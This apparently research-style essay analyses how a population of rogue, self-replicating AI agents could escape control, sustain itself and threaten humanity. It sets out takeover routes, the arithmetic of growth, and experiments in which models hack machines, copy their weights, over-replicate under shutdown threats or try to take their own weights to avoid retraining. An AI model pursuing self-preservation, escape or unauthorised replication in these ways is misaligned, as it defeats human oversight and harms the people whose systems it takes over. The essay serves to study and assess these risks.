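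Karnofsky describes a route for each case. In one, companies deploy AI systems throughout the economy, and the systems mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. They would still need at least one "headquarters", a place where they can run servers without people shutting them down. Human allies might rent it for them, or the systems might falsify what a company sees so that its server farm appears to be doing its normal work. In the other route, people are cautious and run very few human-level AI systems, so a lot of computing power is used for other things. Karnofsky, borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single agent could hack enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit some human helpers and expand from there. To an outsider, the operation might look like a few people renting servers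 for a trading business.

This second route closely resembles the population model. It works best in a world that has been careful, because the escaped AI would have few lawful AI systems to compete with for hardware.

### How much depends on coordination

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people consistently build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for later essays. Neither the number of copies nor most of the wealth they could earn depends on this premise, but the claim that they would win depends on it almost completely.

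Suppose 1% of the 300 million copies go rogue, each for its own purposes. Three million rogue agents would be a terrible crime problem. But the other 297 million, which are just as able, would still be working for people, and some could help catch the rogues. Karnofsky considers the similar objection that AI systems in many companies and countries would balance one another. He replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the systems side with each other, since the outcome then depends on the total resources of AI systems against those of humans. This is true, but it assumes that the systems side with each other.

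Karnofsky says little about how they would coordinate, beyond a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Communication is probably the easy part, but the agents also need a reason to act together. Copies that each try to keep themselves running have conflicting interests, even though their instructions are identical. Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, in which people wait to act until they see a real chance of winning. Human revolutionaries have trouble judging how many others will join them. Copies of one model might find this easier, because each could estimate what the others would do from what it would do itself. If so, deploying one model everywhere would make coordination easier, but only for agents whose goals already favour a revolt.

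### Two conditions for growth

An escaped population that starts small is dangerous only if it grows, which depends on how the agents get their computing power. The numbers below illustrate the conditions for growth and are not estimates for any real system.

Take first a population that pays its way. Each agent earns $y$ dollars a day and spends $c$ on running costs, a new copy costs $k$ to set up, and defenders remove a fraction $r$ of the agents each day. If the agents spend their whole surplus on copying, the population grows when

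$$\frac{y-c}{k}>r$$

Say that an agent earns $40 a day and pays $28 for its computing, which leaves $12, and that a new copy costs $240 in deposits, false documents and other set-up. The population then adds 5% a day. If defenders remove 3% a day, it grows by 2%, and the doubling time is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.02}\approx 35\ \text{days}$$

At that rate, 1,000 agents would become about 1.4 million in a year if nothing else changed. If defenders removed 6% a day instead, the population would shrink by 1% a day and halve in about 69 days.

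Whether the condition is met depends on how quickly agents save and how quickly they are removed. An agent needs 20 days to save for one copy. At a removal rate of 3% a day, it lasts 33 days on average, long enough to pay for about 1.7 copies, but at 6% it lasts about 17 days, enough for about 0.8.

Small changes in prices change the surplus a lot, because it is the difference between two larger numbers. If pay falls by 20%, from $40 to $32, the surplus falls by two-thirds, to $4. New agents then add only 1.7% a day to the population, which is less than the lower removal rate, so the population shrinks.

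Luck also matters when there are only a few agents. Suppose copies and removals happen at random, at average rates of 5% and 3% a day. A population that starts with one agent then has a 60% chance of dying out, even though it meets the condition for growth. If it starts with ten agents, the chance is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that removals are independent, but if all ten agents rent their machines through one stolen credit card, closing one account removes them all.

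A population that spreads by breaking into machines pays no rent, so its growth depends on how many successors an agent leaves before the owner of its machine notices. It grows when

$$\text{attempts per hour}\times\text{success rate}\times\text{hours survived}>1$$

Suppose an agent attempts one break-in an hour and 6% of attempts succeed. If it survives for 10 hours, it leaves 0.6 successors on average. A hundred such agents would lead to about 150 more successful break-ins before the spread died out. If each survives for 50 hours, it leaves three successors on average, and the population triples with every generation. Researchers can measure the success rate on test networks. Survival time determines whether the population in this example dies out or grows, but it is harder to study in a laboratory because it depends on how quickly real defenders respond.

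The condition also assumes unlimited targets. If each agent would otherwise produce three successors, growth stops once two-thirds of the suitable machines are occupied or no longer vulnerable. A conventional worm can run on an office laptop or a home router, but a copy that carries a large model's weights needs enough memory and the right chips, which rules out many machines.

### Selection without a designer

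Both conditions assume that the agents are all alike. If agents differ in ways that they pass on, the kinds that spread fastest become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, builds a general argument on this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these requires genes, or even reproduction, so Hendrycks argues that they apply to AI systems too.

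He also appeals to the Price equation, a mathematical description of how a trait becomes more or less common. When successors inherit the trait exactly, the equation takes a simple form:

$$\Delta \bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is how much of the trait an individual has, $w$ is the number of individuals it contributes to the next generation (including itself, if it survives), and bars mark averages. If individuals with more of the trait tend to contribute more, the covariance is positive and the average level of the trait rises.

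Suppose that 1% of the agents in the paying population have an extra line in their instructions that makes them harder to notice, so defenders remove 1.5% of them a day instead of 3%. Their number grows by 3.5% a day, while the number of other agents grows by 2%. After about 315 days, they make up half of the population. The line might have been added by accident, and no agent had to intend the result.

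Hendrycks is mostly concerned with lawful competition between companies and between countries. In one of his examples, a careful company tells its agents not to break the law, while a less responsible one tells them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they tend to perform better, and other companies imitate them. Hendrycks expects this kind of competition to make the most influential AI systems "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He thinks a single AI escaping a laboratory and suddenly controlling the world is less likely than many AI systems gradually becoming more competent.

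His definition of selfishness is very broad. He often counts it as selfish behaviour when an AI system automates a job and a person loses work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts it as selfish when an AI system helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret. Selection quite plausibly favours AI systems that are selfish in this sense, but many of them would be ordinary commercial products.

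The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but compare it to domestication. Developers and customers decide which AI systems to copy and can favour obedient ones, just as breeders choose which animals reproduce and can favour docile ones. The more that foresighted people direct the process, the less reason there is to expect AI systems to have the traits that evolution gave wild animals. Even ruthless competition between companies might not favour selfish systems if buyers want safe ones.

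This is a good objection to Hendrycks's argument about markets, but it barely applies to the rogue population, because nobody is breeding it. According to a summary of Boudry's view by the website Human Progress, people should avoid creating AI systems that evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments. Boudry himself thinks selection is a better-supported route to selfish machines than instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), published in Quillette, he points out that Darwinian selection has demonstrably produced selfish and aggressive creatures and works in software too, while instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about cognition and motivation.

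Selection needs variation, however, and a model that spreads by copying its weights produces none, so it cannot evolve, as Arend Hintze points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026). Hintze also built tiny language models that reproduce less exactly, by writing a short program that trains their offspring. In three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies, and every change in the rest was fatal, because nearly any error breaks a program. After Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, a change in one of them passed to later generations. Small models of this kind can evolve, but Hintze found that it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

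Besides its weights, an agent has instructions and notes. These are ordinary text, which still works after most small changes, and agents often write to the files as they work. So in the near term, selection in a rogue population would probably act mostly on text. It could make the agents better at hiding or more inclined to copy themselves, but only within the limits of the model they run on.

### Copied weights, copied files and spreading personas

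Agents can also spread without copying the model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) describes this possibility using OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular early in 2026. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes of text. The harness is free to download, and the agent sends its requests to a model on a company's servers. To replicate, the agent rents a server, installs the harness, copies its text files across and starts the program.

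*Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model take up about a terabyte. A home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second would need more than nine days to send them, compared with about a second for a megabyte of text.

The agent is vulnerable because it depends on many other parties. A hosting company can shut down its server, the company that runs the model can refuse its requests, and a bank can close its account. Defenders might also find a security flaw in the harness. None of these is certain to work, since an agent can move to another host, pay in cryptocurrency, or switch to a different company's model. It could also fall back on an open-weight model. But *Personality Self-Replicators* says that for now only the most sophisticated models can run agents for long periods, which gives the few companies that offer them a lot of power to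 intervene.

The essay compares these agents to computer viruses and describes them as unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. According to the essay, models able to copy their own weights are far more dangerous, since a model advanced enough to do that may also be advanced enough to attempt a takeover. This reasoning seems right for a model that has to break out of a well-defended company, but it is less convincing for open-weight models, whose weights any agent can download.

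A third way for AI agents to spread is through people. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes users who help to keep chatbot personas (consistent characters that a model plays) going, often by setting them up on another company's model under the persona's guidance. It treats the persona as the agent and the model as what it runs on. *Persona Parasitology* argues instead that the replicator is an underlying meme, a set of ideas that people pass on, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A dangerous meme could then produce personas that are sincerely harmless, and an investigator would learn little about what is spreading by interviewing them.

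These personas need willing human hosts, so they don't fit the population model, which requires agents to persist without human support. But they suggest one way a rogue population could find the human allies that Karnofsky's scenario relies on.

### Hardware, competition and ageing

The growth conditions describe a population that is small compared with its surroundings. As it gets larger, several things should slow it down.

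The most obvious limit is hardware. One million agents that each pay $28 a day for computing would spend about $10 billion a year. Demand on that scale could raise the price of renting hardware, which would leave agents with less surplus to pay for new copies. Hintze argues that the size of current models would also make covert spread easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. Karnofsky expects AI systems to get around hardware limits by finding ways to run more copies on the same chips. That is plausible for hundreds of millions of copies working openly in data centres, but a small population in hiding has much less labour to spare for research.

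Competition from lawful AI systems may matter even more. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that rogue agents will compete well for the work they can do, because they can charge much less than a person. But they would often be competing with lawful agents, which have the same running costs and can also sign contracts, use the newest model and work without hiding. If competition among lawful agents lowers the price of this work to roughly their running costs, rogue agents earn no surplus and, by the first growth condition, their population stops growing. They would then have to rely on work that lawful agents refuse, such as fraud and extortion. This may pay well, but it harms people, which gives defenders a reason to look for the agents responsible.

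*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states a more general version of this idea. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain flexible influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount. Influence is flexible if its holders can later use it for whatever they turn out to want. If the assumption held, bad goals would not in themselves help a rogue population grow, and a population with 1% of the world's resources could expect to end up with about 1% of the influence.

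Christiano intended this as a premise for other arguments, and he discusses several ways it could fail. People might hand their resources to a misaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. They may also care less about the distant future than some AI systems do, which would give those systems a one-time advantage. In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai objects that people make many mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, and that an AI system that respects its user's wishes has to respect some of those mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage to a rogue system. Dai also doubts that people could copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replies that the AI systems he has in mind would know as much as misaligned ones about which resources are useful, and would gather them while leaving people in control.

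Dai's last objection is somewhat weaker for a population of ordinary agents, because their strategies should be about as hard to understand as those of clever criminals. The more serious problem is the handicap on lawful agents, which have to obey the law and wait for permission when rogue agents don't.

Rogue agents also become outdated, because an agent that has stolen a set of weights keeps them while developers release better models to its competitors and to defenders. Suppose the paying population's pay falls by 5% at the end of each month as newer agents undercut it, while its costs stay the same. After three months, pay has fallen from $40 to about $34 a day, and the population adds only 2.6% a day. Removals at 3% a day now exceed those additions, so the population starts to shrink before it has quite tripled.

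Falling hardware prices would help the agents, and they could switch to newer open-weight models as these appear. Becoming outdated is therefore most a problem for agents tied to one stolen model. Agents that copy only text hardly become outdated as long as the companies whose models they use don't notice them, because those companies keep improving the models.

Finally, the agents may hinder each other, since a hijacked machine is as useful to another rogue agent as to the one that hijacked it. Selection should make this worse, because variants that spread by displacing other rogue agents will also become more common. Karnofsky's argument depends on agents acting together, which is easiest to imagine if they are copies with the same goals. But the more the agents vary, as Hendrycks's argument requires, the less reason they have to act together, so the two dangers cannot simply be added.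 A population could have both cooperation and variation, for example if a few large families of near-identical copies competed with one another.

### From nuisance to catastrophe

A rogue AI population could grow for years and still do no more harm than organised cybercrime, though even cybercrime can be hard to eliminate. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, malicious software that police from eight countries disrupted in 2021 by seizing servers and making arrests. It was spreading again within a year. But a population would need more than this kind of persistence to cause human extinction.

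Large numbers could help by providing more attempts. Suppose that each of a million agents has a one in ten million chance per year of creating a weapon that causes a global catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% a year. But copies of one model are not independent in this way. If the model lacks some skill that the weapon requires, a million copies lack it too, and they may all fail at the same step. Numbers are most dangerous when success depends on luck or on finding one careless supplier, and they help least when the task is simply beyond the model. (A division of labour among different models would help with that, though it again requires the agents to cooperate.)

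People might also come to depend on the agents. In Hendrycks's scenario, especially capable agents become part of power grids and financial systems, so removing them would itself do damage. Karnofsky thinks a headquarters could acquire enough destructive power to make people hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. The agents wouldn't need to be able to win a war to deter an attack.

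A small game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* shows how a side can win without being stronger. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass the turn to B, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A passes, B has the same choices, except that the button gives B the 60% chance of victory. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

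B would press the button, because pressing is worth $0.6\times3=1.8$ to it and passing only 1.5. Knowing this, A can expect 1.8 from pressing and $0.6\times2=1.2$ from passing, but it gets 2 from surrendering. So A surrenders, and B wins because it has nothing to lose, even though the players' chances were equal.

People might be in A's position if a rogue population demanded only to be left alone. They could tolerate that outcome and would not want to risk a disaster to prevent it. But if they expected defeat to mean extinction, they would value B's victory at 0, and their best choice would be to press the button. The mechanism could therefore help a population win tolerance, money or territory, but it works badly for one that people know to be deadly.

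Agents that run on human-built hardware also have a practical reason to keep people alive, because people supply their electricity, replacement chips and repairs. Selection doesn't guarantee restraint, because it favours behaviour that spreads now, whatever the later consequences. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions that kill their rivals' cubs. The killers have more offspring, but lions as a species gain nothing. Similarly, theft or sabotage that benefits each agent individually could spread until it damaged the systems that all of them depend on. The result might be a disaster for people, but it would probably be one for the agents too.

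To outlast humanity, a population of rogue AIs would have to replace human industry. In Karnofsky's scenario, the agents do this from their headquarters, where they build factories, robots and weapons while they continue to earn money and recruit allies. Replacing industry would take a long effort by many specialised agents, most of which would get nothing from it for years. Agents that each try only to keep running and copy themselves have little reason to take part.

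## Experiments on whether AI systems can copy and support themselves

Whether a rogue population grows depends on how often its agents succeed in copying themselves, how much each agent costs to run, and how long it lasts before somebody removes it. Experiments have produced usable figures for copying success against easy targets and for running costs, but almost none for how long agents last.

Most of these experiments measure capability by telling an agent to copy itself and counting how often it succeeds. A few measure propensity by putting an agent in a situation where copying itself would be useful and watching whether it does so without being told to. An agent that scores high on capability is dangerous only if someone, such as a criminal, tells it to copy itself or if it has some other reason to do so.

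### Testing the parts separately

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built *RepliBench* to find out whether language models can already do each part of self-replication. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover the four domains of obtaining resources, taking model weights, installing copies and keeping them running. In 2025 the researchers tested five leading models. The models could rent machines from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and take weights protected only by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers and to set up agents that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication yet.

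The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted. The scoring is more lenient than it sounds, because the score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time still gets

$$1-(1-0.07)^{10}\approx 0.52$$

Allowing ten attempts may be fair for starting a program on a rented machine, but it is generous for an identity check, because a bank may block an applicant after the first failure.

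Scores have risen quickly. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines they ran on.

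AISI still thought these models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an agent would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. Even if nobody tried to stop it, an agent with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time. But test scores also depend on the harness. When AISI spent two weeks improving the harness for its separate set of hacking tasks, the same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Somebody determined to make an agent replicate would presumably put in at least that much effort.

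### The whole sequence, with access provided

Separate scores can't show whether one agent can complete all the steps in a row. A team at Fudan University tested this in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The agent had to create a running copy of itself, with the same functions, on another device it could access. The copy also had to keep working if the original stopped. The team therefore used mainly open-weight models, because a copy of a closed model would still depend on the company's servers.

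The researchers told each of 32 systems to replicate, without telling it how, and gave it ten trials. Eleven succeeded at least once. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), small enough to run on a personal computer. As size rose from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, the success rate rose from 10% to 70%. Ten trials are too few to measure each system's success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. But the results still support the main claim, which is only that some of these systems succeed some of the time.

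OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tested stronger models on replication tasks and reported little risk. The Fudan team suspected that the harness explained part of the difference, but pointed out that the companies had not published enough detail about theirs to check this. Before each command, the Fudan harness made a model write down what it understood, what was missing and its next three steps. The companies had also tested separate sub-tasks, while the Fudan agents had a target machine within reach from the start. They didn't have to rent or break into one, which would probably be the hard part for a real rogue agent.

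The team also tried some variations and found successful runs in every one. In one, the target machine lacked software, disk space or full network access. In another, the researchers told the agent to avoid being shut down. In a third, nobody told the agent to copy itself, but while working on an unrelated task it came across signs that people intended to shut it down. Success in the third variation is evidence that an agent can copy itself without being told to, but a threat model also requires an estimate of how often this happens in situations that nobody designed to provoke it.

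### Copying without instructions

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for this propensity. They asked each model to run an online service on a cluster, a group of computers managed as one pool, and did not mention replication. In one setting, the service was overloaded and the agent could relieve it by starting more instances of itself. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting instances down to save resources, and the agent was instructed to keep the service available. Each model had ten trials per setting.

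Starting some extra instances was the sensible thing to do, so Zhang and colleagues counted how often a model made more than it needed:

$$\text{overuse rate}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{n_t>N_{\text{req}}\}$$

Here $T$ is the number of trials, $n_t$ is the number of copies the agent made in trial $t$, and $N_{\text{req}}$ is the number the task required. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the agent made more copies than required and 0 otherwise. The main finding is that more than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

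Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as copying weights, code and software to other machines without supervision. The agents in their experiment did something much less alarming. They used an ordinary management command to start service instances on a cluster that the researchers had given them permission to use. The closed models ran on their developers' servers throughout, so the agents did not copy those models' weights.

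The results are also a poor guide to any model's general inclination to copy itself. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, made too many copies in every trial where the service was overloaded but in none where instances were being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 had an overuse rate of 0% in the first case and 90% in the second. Zhang and colleagues interpret the Claude result as a sign that threatening a model's core objective can lead to risky replication. But the agent's instructions described keeping the service available as its primary mission, so starting spare instances could simply be an overzealous way of following them.

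Incompetence explains some of the rest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same Shanghai laboratory, describes individual runs from the shutdown setting. The correct response was to set up a separate group of instances that the automatic process would not affect, but 14 of the 21 model variants never managed this. Qwen2.5-72B kept adding instances to the group that was being shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a working new group, saw that the old one was still shrinking, concluded that its fix had failed, and created another. That run counts as overuse, although it happened because the agent misread a status report.

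A further test added a rule against using the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then copied itself in two trials out of ten, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself. When the researchers also warned that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a concerning sign of self-preservation, but copying rose by only one trial, although overuse also rose from none to two. They also write that the Claude models all obeyed the rule, but their figures show Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in all ten trials.

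Their claim that step-by-step reasoning makes models more restrained is also doubtful. In the shutdown setting, they report overuse rates for Qwen3-32B of 70% with reasoning and 40% without. Liu and colleagues report the reverse, 40% with reasoning and 70% without.

Stronger evidence of propensity comes from a different kind of experiment, which Air and colleagues describe in their paper for Palisade. Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. So some models will try to copy themselves without a direct order if researchers give them a strong enough reason.

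Outside such set-ups, AISI found no evidence by late 2025 that models attempt to self-replicate spontaneously. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes signs of autonomy only in controlled experiments. This is the most reassuring result in the area, and AISI has access to many leading models. However, AISI notes that models can sometimes recognise tests, which weakens the result, and it covers only the models available at the time.

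### Breaking in and copying: the Palisade study

In May 2026, Air and colleagues removed the main simplification in the Fudan test by requiring agents to break into the target machine before copying anything to it. The researchers instructed each agent to do this, so the study measures only capability. They built each target with one easily exploited security flaw and no defences. They carried out more than 1,000 runs, counting a run as a success if the copied model answered a query on the new machine.

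The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models couldn't, because their agents reached them over the internet and had no access to the weight files. Instead, they installed the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had left on the starting machine. When Claude Opus 4.6 "replicates" in this study, it therefore produces a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B.

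| Model running the attack | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
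| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The study's most quoted result is the rise in success rate from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The models improved mostly at transferring a very large file, installing the right software and getting a model running, which is ordinary system administration. Opus 4 had already gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. GPT-5 also got into nearly every target but never produced a working copy. The targets were too easy to show how much the models' hacking had improved.

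Comparisons between the groups also need care. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 at 33%, but it had a smaller set of weights to move, and its harness passed the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory, while GPT-5.4 worked alone. The Qwen result still matters more for the population model because it involves an agent copying the weights it runs on, using a single Nvidia A100 data-centre chip.

The higher success rates, which exclude refusals, are closer to the risk from misuse, because a criminal can reword a request until the model complies or retrain an open-weight model not to refuse. But refusals matter for an unattended chain of copies, because a refusal stops the copying. Qwen3.5-122B's refusal rate varied widely by target, at 62% for the first, zero for the second and 78% for the third set.

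### From one copy to a chain

For a population to form, each copy must be able to produce another. Air and colleagues tested this by saving the exact state of a machine after a successful copy, then setting that copy to attack a new target. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, an agent with one attempt per target would complete all three about once in 900 tries. A real agent could keep trying, and at 6% it would need about 16 attempts on average to produce one copy.

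The researchers then ran a continuous chain on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with one written instruction and did not intervene while the chain ran. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the instruction and started the copy, which did the same on the third. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there. This shows that such a chain can work, but one completed chain is not enough to estimate a success rate.

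Three copies in 161 minutes is about one every 54 minutes. The upper limit on growth at that pace is about 13.4 doublings in 12 hours, which would turn one agent into roughly 11,000. This assumes that every copy keeps making new copies and that every attempt succeeds. If a third of attempts succeed, as they did for Qwen3.6-27B against the first target, the same calculation gives fewer than 50 agents. With a 6% success rate, it gives about two.

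Even those lower figures depend on an endless supply of suitable machines. Air and colleagues told each agent where its next target was, and made sure it had a known type of flaw, enough disk space and the right chips. They did not test whether agents could find such machines on the internet. They expect this to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, since only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable chips. The forecast also does not account for people who might notice the copies and switch them off.

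Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, made a similar criticism in comments to the Guardian, reported by Futurism. He compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less scary on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. He also thought the models' size would make them easy to detect, because they would have to send 100 gigabytes across the network each time they took over a machine. He accepted that this was probably the first time a model had exploited flaws to copy itself onto a new server.

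The point about soft targets is right, and Air and colleagues list the same weakness among their study's limitations. The point about noise is a bit less secure. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and copying them would stand out on an office network. But an agent needs machines with AI chips, whose owners often move large models anyway. Some agents in the study also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, which looks even more like normal work. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. That median comes from ordinary intrusions, though, and an intruder that occupies a company's most expensive hardware may be detected sooner.

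Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI going out of control on its own. The study supports that priority, since every agent in it was following instructions. But how a population starts matters less for what happens afterwards, because one started by a criminal could keep spreading after the criminal lost control of it.

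### Paying for hardware, or taking it

An agent that rents its hardware has to earn more than it spends. Air and colleagues estimate that renting one Nvidia A100 chip costs $1 to $2 an hour, so an agent running Qwen3.6-27B would owe $24 to $48 a day before it saved anything towards a copy. The larger Qwen3.5-122B needs two Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or $120 to $192 a day. The larger model might earn more, but it would have to earn about four or five times as much to break even.

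There is less evidence on whether AI systems can earn money than on whether they can copy themselves. The AISI results suggest that models are relatively good at obtaining money and buying computing power in simplified tasks. Running a business is much harder. A rogue agent would need customers who keep paying, and it would have to replace accounts as companies closed them and cover its costs even in bad weeks. A persuasive test would give an agent a small budget, charge it for every hour of computing, and leave it alone for months. It would measure profit after computing costs, because an agent with high sales could still be losing money.

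Agents that run on hijacked machines can skip all of this. In the Palisade chain, each copy ran on the chips of the machine it had taken over. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes another example in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*). Researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow built a prototype virus that uses an open-weight model to work out how to infect computers, then runs the model on the machines it infects. It therefore needs neither a company's model service nor an income. Clark calls such viruses self-sustaining, which is fair with regard to computing power, but they still depend on the machines' owners to pay for electricity and repairs.

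### Copies that can change

Every successful copy in the Palisade study used its source's weights or a fresh download of them. Exact copies can't evolve, and Hintze's experiments show that this limit is hard to get around.

In one set of experiments, he let tiny models copy their own weights with small random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because the changes damaged the copying program faster than selection could remove the damage. In another 12 populations, a change that switched mutation off spread, so their members copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. Selection had favoured reliable copying over the ability to adapt, which is reassuring about the risk of open-ended evolution in a rogue population.

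Hintze's other approach was for a model to train its successor from scratch. Five leading models and two open-weight models of around 30 billion parameters could write a program that made a tiny model reproduce this way, but the smaller models he tried could not. To test whether a real language model could pass on its abilities, he used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. The parent generated two billion tokens (short pieces of text) to train its offspring. After about two days on a rented chip, the offspring beat random guessing on standard tests by about a third as much as its parent did. He estimates that producing 100 better offspring, each trained on five times as much text, would take about four and a half years on one high-end consumer graphics card.

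An organisation with thousands of chips could do this much faster, but it could also use them to train a better model. For a rogue agent, copying the files takes far fewer resources and loses nothing. However, one of Hintze's lineages of very small replicators evolved a perfect controller for a simple game in 1.25 hours on a single chip, and he thinks a small replicator selected to exploit a security weakness is within reach. It would be closer to an unusually adaptable computer virus than to the human-level agents of the population model.

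### Links that remain untested together

The population model requires the same agents to have several abilities at the same time. These experiments test most of those abilities, but only a few of them together.

| Link | Closest test | Joined to other links? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving human control | Taking weights behind simple security, in *RepliBench* | No |
| Obtaining computing power | Breaking into weak machines, in the study by Air and colleagues | Yes, to copying |
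| Earning upkeep | Simplified money and purchasing tasks run by AISI | No |
| Copying repeatedly | The four-machine chain run by Air and colleagues | Yes, to obtaining computing power |
| Surviving removal | Automatic shutdown of instances, in the test by Zhang and colleagues | Only to starting more instances on the same cluster |
| Doing harm in aggregate | None of these experiments | No |

Most importantly, none of these experiments tested copying while somebody was trying to stop it. The automatic process in the cluster test followed a fixed routine and did not look for the agent's new instances. A human defender would look for them and would fix the flaw that let the agent in. The copies in the Palisade chain faced no opposition.

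Multiplying the separate success rates together wouldn't fill this gap, because the links affect one another. Sending 119 gigabytes as fast as possible works best in a copying test, but on a monitored network it may get the agent caught. The agent could send the files more slowly, which would leave it time for fewer copies, or use a smaller model, which might be worse at breaking in. Researchers could test the combined effect by running Palisade's agents on a network that a professional security team is defending and measuring whether new copies appear faster than the team removes them.

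## Experiments on whether more capable models behave like maximisers

Researchers can directly test skills such as copying files or hacking, but they have to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. If the maximiser model is right, then as systems become more capable, their choices should fit one stable set of goals more closely, and they should resist being switched off or having those goals changed. No coherence theorem guarantees either outcome, so the evidence has to come from experiments on existing models.

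### Preferences that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferences of 23 language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options swapped, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

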